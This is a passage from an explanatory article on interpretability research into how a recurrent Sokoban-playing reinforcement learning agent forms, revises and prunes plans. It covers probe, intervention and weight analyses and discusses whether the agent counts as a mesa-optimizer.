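The behavioural evidence on this is mixed. The DRC's advantage over FAR.AI's ResNet is larger on hard levels (42.8% against 26.2%) than on ordinary ones, which seems to suggest that recurrence matters most when a level demands planning. Yet when Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared many saved copies of both networks, a ResNet and a DRC that did equally well on ordinary levels also did about equally well on hard ones. Guez and colleagues also trained a DRC(9,1), which replaces three layers run three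 times with nine different layers run once. It did slightly better than the DRC(3,3) on medium levels (94% against 91.5%). Within a move, extra layers seem to help about as much as repeating the same ones, as the objection would predict, though the DRC(9,1) still carries its memory from one move to the next.

Gains from repetition can also come from a very simple rule. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier FAR.AI experiment with a recurrent network trained on 9×9 mazes and applied to a 33×33 one. The network treats any square with only one open neighbour as a wall, unless it is the start or the goal, because the square leads nowhere. That may turn the next square into a dead end, and so on, until only the route is left. Larger mazes need more repetitions, so such a network benefits from time to think, but it never compares complete routes. The post nevertheless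 calls it "technically a learned optimizer", because it can connect any two points, and adds that its range of goals is very limited. Whether an algorithm counts as an optimizer can therefore be disputed even when the algorithm is known.

Bush and colleagues call the gain from thinking steps "planning-like behavior" because an agent capable of planning could use the time to refine its plan. Planners should therefore pass this test, but so would an agent using dead-end filling. More tests of this kind could make the search hypothesis more or less plausible without settling it, because the definition concerns how the network arrives at its moves.

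FAR.AI acknowledged in a blog post that the details of the internal process remained "mysterious". Taufeeque and colleagues later analysed the network's weights and presented their work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

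## Evidence from probes and interventions: plans that are formed, revised and acted on

To find out whether the DRC agent's gains from thinking time come from planning, Bush and colleagues examined and altered its activations while it played. They first needed a definition of planning that applies to a model-free agent, because the usual one in reinforcement learning requires a model of the environment.

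### Planning without an explicit world model

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, not "background planning", in which an agent uses a model during training to improve its policy.

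An appendix to the paper compares this definition with older ones. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. The neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel define it as selecting actions by "the desirability of their outcomes". Definitions in reinforcement learning usually also require the agent to work out those outcomes by interacting with a world model. Bush and colleagues relax only that condition, because a model-free agent would automatically fail it. Under their definition, the agent must still predict consequences, but it can use any method.

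*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a blog post about the study, defines an explicit model as one that someone introduced to approximate the environment. This definition covers networks whose layers programmers arranged to imitate a planner, so TreeQN has an explicit model and the DRC agent doesn't.

The evaluation condition is the closest to the definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires a system to look for outputs that score high on an explicit objective. But Bush and colleagues do not require such an objective, and they accept "avoiding or improving bad plans" as evidence of evaluation. An agent could therefore plan in their sense without being a mesa-optimizer.

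### Reading plans with probes

What happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square. They looked for two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction of the agent's move the next time it steps onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

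Each concept has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign it only after the episode ended.

Their smallest probe, called a 1×1 probe, sees only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. (They used the ConvLSTM's cell state, the part of its memory that the gates update.) For each label *k*, the probe has a vector of 32 weights, *w_k*, and it gives the label a score

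l_k = w_k · g

where *g* is the vector of activations at the square. It then picks the label with the highest score. Five labels with 32 weights each make 160 parameters, which is far too few for the probe to work out a route by itself. A larger 3×3 probe also sees the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 parameters. Baseline probes look at the same squares of the board itself instead of the activations.

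The agent never returns to most squares, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. The F1 score for one label is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the probe is right when it gives that label) and recall (how many of the squares with that label it finds). Macro F1 averages the five scores with equal weight, so a rare direction counts as much as "never". Averaging the scores they report for each label gives:

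| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1×1 baseline is a weak comparison because its only input is what its square holds, such as a wall or a box. It scored zero on three of the four directions. The 3×3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and it still does much worse than a 1×1 probe on the activations. Adding the neighbouring squares improves the baseline far more than it improves the probes on the network, which suggests that the agent stores most of the information about a square at that square.

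The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of upcoming moves. They trained probes to predict each of the next ten moves from a layer's activations for the whole board. These probes had 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as the 1×1 probes, but only slightly outperformed a baseline. The agent's plan therefore seems to be more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves. Where paths cross, such a map doesn't show which one the agent will take first, although the order of pushes matters.

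When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, most of the arrows formed routes from particular boxes to particular targets. The box routes contained far fewer mistakes than the decoded path for the agent itself, which was most often wrong where the agent would walk without pushing anything. The researchers suspect that the agent mainly plans the pushes and then fits its movements around them. In the FAR.AI network, Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan representation that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead.

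High probe scores do not prove that the network uses the information the probe decodes, and a probe can pick up a feature that only correlates with a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues later identified path channels in the FAR.AI network, which let them read planned pushes without training a probe.

### How plans form and change

Bush and colleagues applied the probes after every tick to watch the plans develop. Some routes grew forwards from a box, a few squares at a time, and others grew backwards from a target until they met a box or another partial route. Several routes could grow during the same tick. They compare this to bidirectional search, a standard technique that searches from the start and the goal at once until the two searches meet. Sokoban suits this technique well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to begin.

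Some plans also changed over time. In one level, the decoded plan first routed the upper-left box down a corridor to the nearest target. That push would have blocked the corridor, leaving the agent unable to get behind the box or to reach another box beyond it. Over the following ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the plan routed two boxes to the left-most target during the first three ticks. Only one of them could reach any other target, and over the next two ticks the plan redirected that box.

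To measure improvement over time, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. They decoded the plan after each tick and compared it with what the agent later did. The macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts and in all three layers. The score measures agreement with later behaviour, although they treat it as a measure of the plan's quality. An agent that settled on a bad route and followed it would also score well. The rise therefore shows that the plan approaches the one the agent will carry out. The agent also solves more levels after waiting, and together the two findings suggest that the plans get better.

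Another set of levels tests more directly how the agent uses the extra time. Each level has a winding corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and a second box and target side by side at the entrance. Pushing the near box onto the near target looks attractive but blocks the corridor. The researchers built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, and one, two and three steps for the successively longer ones. In the examples they show, the agent's planned path grows backwards from the far box. Once the path reaches the entrance, the plan for the near box changes, and the agent pushes that box out of the way.

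This is stronger evidence than the overall gain from thinking time, because the time required grows with the distance that information has to travel. A rule that spread a signal from square to square would take longer in a longer corridor, but there is no obvious reason why a rule that only detected a dangerous entrance would. Whether spreading a signal in this way amounts to searching over possible outputs is a further question.

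### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

If the agent acts on the decoded plans, changing them should change what it does. A probe's weights provide a way to try this. To push the network towards representing label *k* at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector for that label to the activations there:

g′ = g + w_k

They designed two types of level, each with a short route and a long route. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk either route to the area that contains the boxes and targets. In Box-Shortcut levels, it can push one of the boxes along either route to a target. They drew 25 levels of each type and expanded each set to 200 with rotations and reflections. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. An intervention succeeds if the agent solves the level by the long route.

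In one Box-Shortcut level, three boxes are already next to targets and the fourth is further away. Without an intervention, the decoded plan after four steps takes the fourth box along the short route. The long route begins with a push to the right. At the start of the episode, the researchers add the "never" vector for box pushes at every square of the short route and the "right" vector at the fourth box's starting square. They keep adding "never" at every step but stop adding "right" as soon as the agent has pushed the box off that square. With the intervention, the decoded plan after four steps follows the long route. From then on, no added vector specifies the next push, and the agent still has to push the box around the remaining corners and place the other three. The trial counts as a success once the agent has solved the whole level this way.

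The researchers altered only one square of the long route. The network itself had to produce the rest of the route, along with the pushes that carried it out. The unaltered squares are therefore more informative than the altered one, where a new arrow is expected because adding *w_k* to a square's activations raises the probe's score for label *k* there by the squared length of *w_k*.

As a control, they repeated the experiment with vectors from untrained, randomly initialized probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the percentage of successful interventions:

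| Intervention | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | trained | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent-Shortcut | random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box-Shortcut | trained | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box-Shortcut | random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The Box-Shortcut result in the final layer is the most convincing because random vectors almost never produced the long route there, although its success rate is lower than the Agent-Shortcut rate. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the random results had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points in the final layer, so some random vectors must have worked quite often. One likely reason is that these levels have only two paths, so anything that repels the agent from the short one will send it down the other. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and kept only the directional ones, success fell much more in Agent-Shortcut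 levels than in Box-Shortcut levels. They infer that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares, and plans routes for boxes in some other way.

The strength of the intervention matters too. Weak vectors changed too little, and very strong ones probably pushed the activations outside the range the network normally produces. Interventions also do not always work best in the layer where probes read the plan most accurately. The 1×1 probes read box pushes most accurately in layer 2, but interventions on those pushes succeeded more often in layer 3.

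All of these interventions make the agent play worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to improve its play, using 200 "Cutoff" levels similar to the corridor levels. The agent solves most of these levels when given thinking time, but none without it. In one version, the researchers added to the corridor's entrance the vector for the agent stepping inside, as if the agent had already extended its plan back from the far end. In another, they added to the near box the vector for pushing it aside. Both interventions enabled the agent to solve levels it would otherwise have failed, without extra thinking time.

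In layer 2, trying to change the agent's planned path worked very well, but trying to change the planned push of the box did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, changing the planned push worked much better than changing the path. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, then adjusts the box routes in layer 3.

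### Emergence in training and in other networks

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the copy solved only when given five thinking steps. Copies whose activations predicted future moves more accurately also gained more from thinking time, and both abilities emerged early in training. The copies that gained most also showed the most improvement in their decoded plans during the thinking steps.

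This is what one would expect if the agent used thinking time to improve its plans. It is much weaker evidence of a causal link than the interventions are, because many abilities improve together early in training. A half-trained agent may also behave more erratically, which would lower the probe scores even if its internal plans were just as clear.

The study also found the two concepts in a DRC(1,9), which has a single layer, and a DRC(9,1), which has a single tick, and interventions could steer both networks. The DRC(9,1) represented the concepts reliably only in its later layers. A 24-block ResNet, which has no memory between moves, gave similar results. Its probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth layer and those for the agent's path until about the sixteenth, which may mean that it plans the pushes first. Interventions worked best in the first layer, although probes were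 more accurate in later ones. The plans that Bush and colleagues show for this network are less impressive, since by the tenth layer it had a successful plan in only two of four levels. In their conference slides, they call the ResNet evidence preliminary. If it is confirmed, planning in Sokoban does not depend on recurrence.

The results from Mini PacMan, a maze game with food to eat and ghosts to avoid, are less clear. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on the game and found little sign that it represented the agent approach direction. Probes did better at predicting which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but the researchers were unsure exactly what the network was representing. The decoded paths seemed to have no fixed length and to grow forwards, often to a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat. The researchers did not report interventions for this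 agent.

*Interpreting planning in model-free RL* also reports a maze experiment, in which a DRC agent trained on mazes of up to 25×25 squares formed internal routes through mazes as large as 199×199 when it had enough time. The network clearly learned a procedure that works on mazes far larger than those in its training. Such generalization does not show that a network compares alternative routes, because the dead-end filling rule from FAR.AI's earlier maze experiment would also extend to larger mazes.

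### The findings as a checklist

Du and Chung, who tested in October 2026 whether AI agents could rediscover these results, needed an exact list of what there was to find. Before any runs of their system, Station, they divided the findings into 11 items:

| Category | Items | Average recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | The network represents future moves or their effects; it does so several steps ahead; the ConvLSTM cell states contain the information; a local probe can read it | 99% |
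| Planning features | Plans improve over successive ticks; the agent evaluates and revises infeasible or inferior routes; routes grow from both boxes and targets; several partial plans grow in parallel | 64% |
| Intervention | Changing the representations changes the plan as intended; the change uses a probe's vector; it steers the agent from a short plan to a long one | 61% |

In each run, six AI agents worked on the trained network without web access, and an item counted only if their final report supported it with evidence. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 items, or 75.8%. They did not discover that plans grow from both ends. Two other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the items, and most of those were about probing.

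Station's results offer some support for the original findings, since the agents had to run their own experiments. They are not a fully independent replication, because the paper may have been in the underlying models' training data and Stephen Chung co-wrote both studies. Du and Chung report no new property of the Sokoban network. One of the original authors reviewed 24 research proposals in which the agents went beyond the known findings, and rated three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they focused too much on minor details.

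The checklist weights all items equally, but the original evidence is stronger for some than for others. Hundreds of trials support the claim that changing the plan changes the agent's behaviour. The claim that the agent evaluates its plans rests mostly on selected examples, and the checklist has no item for what criterion the agent uses.

### The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans

Bush and colleagues illustrate each pattern of plan formation with five examples, mostly from levels they built to make the plans easy to see. They do not report how often the agent drops an infeasible route. The examples show that the agent can revise its plans this way, but they are a poor guide to how reliably it does so.

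Two groups of examples come closer to a test because the researchers changed the level after play had begun. In one group, they added a wall across the planned route, and the agent formed a new route around it in all five examples. In the other, they removed a wall to open up a shorter route. The agent switched its plan to the shorter route in three examples and kept the longer one in two, though an agent that kept comparing routes by length should have switched every time. The researchers conjecture that the agent marks some routes as complete and stops working on them. With five examples in each group, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that the agent is better at noticing that a route is blocked than that another would be shorter.

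The Cutoff experiment is the best causal evidence for evaluation. When the researchers altered the agent's planned path into the corridor, the network changed what it did with the box, so one part of a plan can override another when the two conflict. This is a kind of evaluation, but it need not involve a score, because a learned rule against pushing a box onto a square the agent needs to walk through would produce the same result.

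It is also hard to establish that the early plans are options the agent considered and rejected. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on what the agent eventually did, using activations from the last tick of each step, so no label in the training data marked a route that the agent considered but never took. When a probe shows such a route at an earlier tick, it is plausible that the agent considered and rejected it, particularly since the same vectors can steer the agent, but the probe scores do not test this. Box push direction raises a similar problem. It predicts what will happen to the boxes given what the agent is going to do, whereas evaluating an alternative requires predicting what would happen if the agent did something else.

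*Interpreting planning in model-free RL* describes the activations as an implicit model of the environment. They represent possible actions and their effects on boxes, but the paper notes that they do not explicitly approximate the environment's full dynamics. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent's criterion for evaluating actions is whether they form a feasible route from a box to a target. They infer this from the plans, which connect boxes to targets even in levels with extra boxes and in levels with no agent on the board. In some of the levels without an agent, the network formed a plan and then lost it many steps later, for unknown reasons.

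At least two mechanisms could produce everything Bush and colleagues observed. The network might assign each candidate route a value and keep the one with the higher value. Or it might extend routes by local rules and erase them where they run into obstacles or each other, without representing how good any route is. Which mechanism it uses matters for whether it meets the definition of a mesa-optimizer. In their slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of actions from a start to a goal, from search, which considers many plans and picks the best according to some criterion. Bush and colleagues found plans and showed that the agent follows them. Showing that it also scores them would require finding activations that track how good a route is, then changing those activations without altering the route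 itself to see whether the agent chooses differently.

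## Evidence from the weights: how the network builds and prunes a plan

Probes show the DRC agent's plan at a given tick, but not how the network gets from one tick's plan to the next. The weights determine that, and they are the same on every level. Taufeeque and colleagues studied the weights of the FAR.AI network, which anyone can download from the repository *Trained learned planners*. In what they call a partial reverse-engineering, they describe how the network starts routes for the boxes, lengthens them, drops those that fail and turns the rest into moves.

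### Path channels

The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers, and the researchers inspected all of them by hand. Most are maps of future moves, which the researchers call path channels. A box-right channel, for example, is active at the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Path channels contain the same kind of arrow map that Bush and colleagues decoded with probes, but one can read it directly from the hidden state.

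| Group | Channels | What activation at a square marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will step off this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined plan | 29 | Planned moves in more than one direction |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Entity | 8 | A target, or in some channels a box or the agent |
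| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

The groups in the first three rows make up the 59 path channels. Some of these channels mark a planned move with a large negative number instead of a positive one, so from here on a "high" activation means a strong signal in whichever sign the channel uses.

To check the labels, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from five features of the current board, such as the positions of boxes and empty targets, and twelve features of the agent's later moves. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels and 0.48 for combined-plan channels. With the board features alone, the correlations were only 0.21, 0.13 and 0.23. The channels therefore carry information about future moves, although the fit is moderate. The researchers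 regard the figures as lower bounds, partly because a path channel may also represent a route that the network later abandons, which counts as an error in the regression.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the agent relies on these channels by erasing the memory of one group of channels at a time and measuring how much the solve rate fell on medium levels.

| Memory erased in | Number of channels | Fall in solve rate |
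|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random selection is the important control, because erasing 59 channels might do more damage than erasing 37, whatever they held. When equal numbers are erased, erasing path channels does about four times as much harm. The agent still solves many levels with no memory in any path channel, probably because it can rebuild a short plan from the board in the three ticks before each move. That would also fit the good results of networks with no memory.

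The box- and agent-movement channels also divide into short-term channels, which represent moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels, which cover roughly 10 to 50 steps. The network needs both when two routes use the same square. Suppose the agent will soon push a box right from a square and much later push a box down from it. The network stores the right push in a short-term channel and the down push in a long-term one. Until the agent pushes right, the short-term right channel suppresses the short-term down channel at that square. The suppression then ends, and the signal from the long-term down channel passes into the short-term down channel. The plan therefore contains some information about the order of moves, which a single map of arrows would lack.

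### How the hidden state changes at each tick

Each layer computes its new hidden state from the encoded board, the hidden state of the layer below and its own hidden state from the previous tick. The full ConvLSTM also has a cell state and a forget gate, which controls how much of the old cell state to keep. Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could leave both out of most of their analysis, which gives a simpler rule:

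h ≈ o ⊙ tanh(μ + i ⊙ j)

Here h is the new hidden state, with one number for each channel at each square. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching numbers, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The constant μ stands in for the average contribution of the old cell state. The three gates i, j and o are grids of numbers that the layer computes afresh at every tick. The first, for example, is

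i = tanh(A ∗ e + B ∗ h_below + C ∗ h_previous + b)

where e is the encoded board, h_below is the hidden state of the layer below, and h_previous is the layer's own hidden state one tick earlier. (The bottom layer has none below it and uses the top layer's state from the previous tick.) A, B and C are learned kernels, ∗ is convolution, and b is a constant. The o gate has the same form with its own weights. The j gate uses a sigmoid function instead of tanh, so its values lie between 0 and 1 and it works like a valve on i.

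The i and o gates can both be negative, so a path channel can represent a planned move, no plan, or a signal against the move, depending on the sign and size of its activation. Most of the planning takes place in the parts of B and C that connect one path channel to another.

The researchers justified the simplification by replacing parts of the network with their average values at the first tick of every move. This reduced the solve rate by 2.66% for the forget gate and 21.28% for the cell state. When they replaced i, j, o or the hidden state, the agent solved no levels. The loss from replacing the cell state is too large to ignore, so the simple rule captures the main computation but leaves out something that some levels require. The simplification also keeps the network's memory, because the previous hidden state enters every gate.

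### Starting and lengthening a path

The encoder applies only linear operations, so the researchers could merge its kernels with those of the gates. The merged kernels cover 9×9 squares and map the coloured pixels directly to a gate. In the box-right channels, they respond to a box a few squares to the left or a target a few squares to the right. As soon as the agent observes a level, the network therefore marks a short path leading right from each box and another leading into each target from the left. The channels for the other directions do the same, and most of these short paths lead nowhere useful.

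The network then lengthens the paths with plan extension kernels, the learned weights that carry activation from one square's planned move to a neighbouring square. They link neighbouring squares because pushing a box right from square *s* moves it one square to the right, so its next push has to start there.

| Extension | If the network plans this | It also activates this |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, forwards | a push right from *s* | a push right from the square to the right of *s* |
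| Straight, backwards | a push right from *s* | a push right from the square to the left of *s* |
| Turn, forwards | a push right from *s* | a push down from the square to the right of *s* |
| Turn, backwards | a push down from *s* | a push right from the square to the left of *s* |

The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to continue in one direction until something stops it, and only then turns. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as part of a learned transition model because they encode how each action changes positions. The kernels also explain why Bush and colleagues, using probes on the other DRC agent, saw routes grow from boxes and targets at the same time.

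Each kernel moves a signal by only one square, but the network has several channels for every direction, spread over three layers, so a path can grow by several squares before the agent moves again. On one 20×20 level, paths had reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

The researchers plotted every kernel that links one box-down channel to another, and they report that many show the ideal pattern but most do not. The four rules describe the kernels' combined effect, so no single kernel has to implement any of them cleanly.

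### Stopping a path

On their own, the extension kernels would continue a path straight through a target. The network prevents this by adding negative activation from the encoder and the entity channels at walls, targets and squares next to boxes. In one example, the researchers took a finished path leading right from a box to a target and measured each contribution to the box-right channel separately. The extension kernels spread activation onto the squares of the box and the target, and negative activation from the encoder and target channels counteracted it.

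A similar mechanism updates the plan as the agent plays. After each move, the encoder detects the new positions of the agent and the boxes and sends the path channels a signal opposite in sign to the plan, which deletes the move just made. The path therefore shortens from its start, and the network doesn't have to recompute it from scratch.

### Settling conflicts between directions

Two paths often compete for the same box. The researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. At first the two routes have similar activations, with the down-first route slightly stronger. During steps 1 and 2, the gap widens and the down-first route shuts off the other, leaving only one active direction at the box's square.

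The cause is mutual inhibition between the short-term path channels. At each square, each direction's activation reduces the others, and the strongest loses the least. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. An invented rule illustrates how it turns a near-tie into a decision. If *a* and *b* are the activations for down and right, each tick replaces *a* with 2*a* − *b* and *b* with 2*b* − *a*, keeping both between 0 and 1.

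| Tick | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The gap triples at each tick until only one direction remains. The real network has many more channels and different weights, but the same kind of feedback.

To confirm the cause, the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, and the network never selected one. This is good evidence that these weights select the route, although it comes from one specially built level.

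The inhibition acts only on short-term channels, so plans for the distant future can coexist at a square until one of them becomes imminent. It also makes the strength of an activation matter, because the stronger path survives. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore compare the activations to a value function, and this comparison is central to their case for calling the agent a mesa-optimizer.

The pattern of inhibition emerged about 19 million steps into the network's 2 billion steps of training. By 70 million steps, extra thinking time had a strong effect on the solve rate. This order makes sense if the benefit of thinking time depends on the network's ability to settle on one route, but it doesn't establish that the inhibition caused the effect.

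### Backing out of a dead end

A path that runs into a wall presents a different problem, because the network has to remove squares it has already marked. The researchers traced how it does this on a 20×20 level with three important squares, which they labelled D1, D2 and D3. Counting ticks from 0 at the start of the level:

1. By tick 3, paths are growing forwards from the box and backwards from the target.
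2. The backward path reaches D1, where it can continue upwards or turn left. Growing upwards from the target means planning to push the box down, so this option belongs to the box-down channels. Turning left belongs to the box-right channels. The box-down activation is much higher because the straight kernels have larger weights, and the path continues upwards.
3. At D2 the path meets a wall. It turns, continues in a box-right channel and runs into another wall at D3.
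4. By tick 16, the o gate has produced a strong negative activation at D3. The plan extension kernels carry this back along the path towards D2, just as they would carry a positive activation.
5. The negative signal weakens the box-down activation at D1. The box-right activation there is no longer suppressed, and the path sets off again in the other direction.
6. By tick 28, it has joined the path from the box, and the plan is complete.

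Step 4 uses the kernels that extend a path forwards. This path grew backwards from the target, so the box would reach its newest square, D3, before the others. Extending forwards from D3 therefore leads back along the path towards the target. If a path had grown forwards from a box, the network would need the kernels that extend paths backwards to carry a negative signal to its start. The network already has both sets because it builds plans from both ends, so it can prune paths without a separate mechanism.

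The DRC agent also doesn't seem to need a list of untried branches, because the weights that favour a turn at D1 are always present and the turn becomes active when its competitor weakens. The maze network in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* only ruled out squares, whereas the DRC agent extends particular paths and retracts them when they fail.

To test the explanation, the researchers replaced each negative activation at the wall squares near D3 with its absolute value. The network no longer backed out, and by tick 28 it had formed a plan that ran through the wall.

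They then repeated the intervention using play on 512 levels. They looked for squares where a planned move lost more than half its activation in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative in the path channel. In each case, they made the neighbour's activation positive and counted the intervention as a success if the planned move did not weaken.

| Channels | Successful interventions |
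|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1% ± 5.0 |
| Short-term | 48.9% ± 3.3 |

The result is strong for long-term channels, but the intervention failed about half the time for short-term channels. The researchers explain that negative activations in short-term channels also contribute to the winner-takes-all mechanism and to heuristics for avoiding deadlocks, which means many of the declines in their sample may have been unrelated to dead ends.

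Both percentages may overstate the importance of negative activation. Making a negative neighbour positive removes the signal against the planned move, but it also adds one in favour of it, because the extension kernels spread positive activation to nearby squares. Setting the neighbour to zero would separate the two effects. The experiment also started from squares where activation had already collapsed, so it doesn't measure how often the network meets a dead end and escapes.

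### From plan to move

The box-movement channels determine where the boxes should go, but the agent can only act by moving itself. To push a box down, it must stand one square above the box. The researchers found kernels that copy the activation of a box-down channel into an agent-down channel one square higher up. These kernels also help pick one path when several run in parallel. The agent-movement channels also have extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box and stop at the squares the two occupy. This is consistent with what Bush and colleagues suspected about their agent, that it mainly plans pushes and then fits its own movements around them.

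The plan at this stage covers many squares, and the network extracts a single action from it over the three ticks of a move. At the first tick, one channel detects the agent's square. Four other channels, one for each direction, combine this with the agent's planned path, and by the second tick the channel for the correct direction is strongly active at that square. Another four channels take the highest value from each of these direction channels and spread it over the whole board. At the third tick, the final layers determine the action from these board-wide values.

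The researchers edited these eight next-action channels to make the agent take a random action at any chosen step, and the edits worked very reliably with either set of four. This confirms the last step in the chain, where these channels determine the agent's next action. It is weaker evidence of planning, because channels so close to the output would control the next move in almost any network, whether or not it planned.

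### Repairing failures on large levels

An account of a mechanism is more convincing if it predicts how to fix the mechanism's failures. To run the network on boards larger than those in training, Taufeeque and colleagues had replaced its final layers, which contain about 800,000 parameters, with a 135-parameter probe. The probe predicted the next action with 77.9% accuracy. Besides failing on zig-zag levels larger than 15×15, the network failed on the level with D1, D2 and D3 when it was enlarged to 30×30 or 40×40, though it solved the 20×20 version.

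On the 40×40 version, the activations in the path channels fade as a path gets longer, and the plan can't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. The training boards were only 10×10, so the weights never had to carry a signal much further. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the other level up to 40×40.

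A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why such a small change can have a large effect. If a path kept 80% of its activation at each new square, only about 4% would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 would raise the share kept at each square to 96%, leaving about 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so the signal would grow with distance until the tanh function limited it. Multiplying by 1.4 also disrupts the real network. On the 40×40 level, its plan became stuck in a loop, it could no longer back out and try other paths, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step. Pruning evidently requires paths that are weak enough to be suppressed.

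The repair supports the claim that fading activations caused these failures, but it is weaker evidence for the exact role of the path channels. The researchers also tried strengthening only the path channels' kernels, or all the network's weights, and neither worked as well. If the path channels alone maintained long plans, one would expect strengthening their kernels to be enough, so something else in the hidden state seems to help. Even the modified network fails on much larger levels, where the activations fade again.

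### What remains unexplained

The researchers reverse-engineered a single trained network. They are fairly confident that any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban without a model works the same way, because networks trained by separate teams have similar skill and also benefit from thinking time, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. They studied no other architecture in the same depth, and expect that a transformer, an ordinary convolutional network, or a DRC trained on another game might learn a different algorithm. The kernels that carry a path from square to square suit a network whose memory is laid out like the board, and other networks would have to store and extend plans differently.

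In the DRC agent, 21 of the 96 channels have no label. The researchers write that these channels are not very useful to the network, which fits the small effect of erasing memory outside the path channels. But they may still take part in planning. In the regression test, features of the board and of future moves together predicted their activations with a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.16 for the board alone. They therefore seem to carry some information about what the agent will do, in a form the researchers did not recognize. Several of the labels are also uncertain. The notes on individual channels include entries such as "unclear" and a guess that one channel is "probably doing search" in the first few steps.

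The labels came largely from manual work. Standard methods for finding the important parts of a network, including network pruning, automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, did not work well here. In their conference talk, Taufeeque and colleagues suggested the network as a test case for automating this kind of research. The AI agents that Du and Chung tested struggled to get from probing to deeper explanations, so independently checking the full account may take considerable effort.

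The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The known mechanisms build a route for each box, but they don't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. This is a serious gap because the order of pushes matters so much in Sokoban.

Details that should not matter can also affect the agent's plan. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes the plan in a way that doesn't follow what would be optimal. The winner-takes-all mechanism could amplify a tiny difference into a different route, but the researchers don't know why such details affect the activations.

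## Whether refining a plan counts as searching over possible outputs

To be a mesa-optimizer, the DRC agent must search through possible outputs, plans or similar for ones that score high. It builds routes for boxes, lengthens them and drops those that fail. This resembles search, but the network never produces several finished plans and picks one. In *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of their paper on the agent's weights, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compare the agent's mechanisms to classical bidirectional search but add that the algorithm is also "unlike classical search in some ways".

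### The four components of a search algorithm

An appendix to the paper on the weights lists four things a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model for determining which states an action leads to, a heuristic function for choosing which states to expand next, and a value function for choosing a plan when the search ends. The A* algorithm has all four. In Sokoban, each state is a complete arrangement of the boxes and player. A* repeatedly takes the arrangement with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining, and works out which arrangement each possible action would lead to.

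| Component | A* on a Sokoban level | DRC agent | Does the agent have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Complete arrangements, including future ones | The current board, with planned moves marked on it for each box | In part |
| Transition model | The rules of the game | Plan extension kernels, plus signals that stop a path at walls and targets | Yes, for one box at a time |
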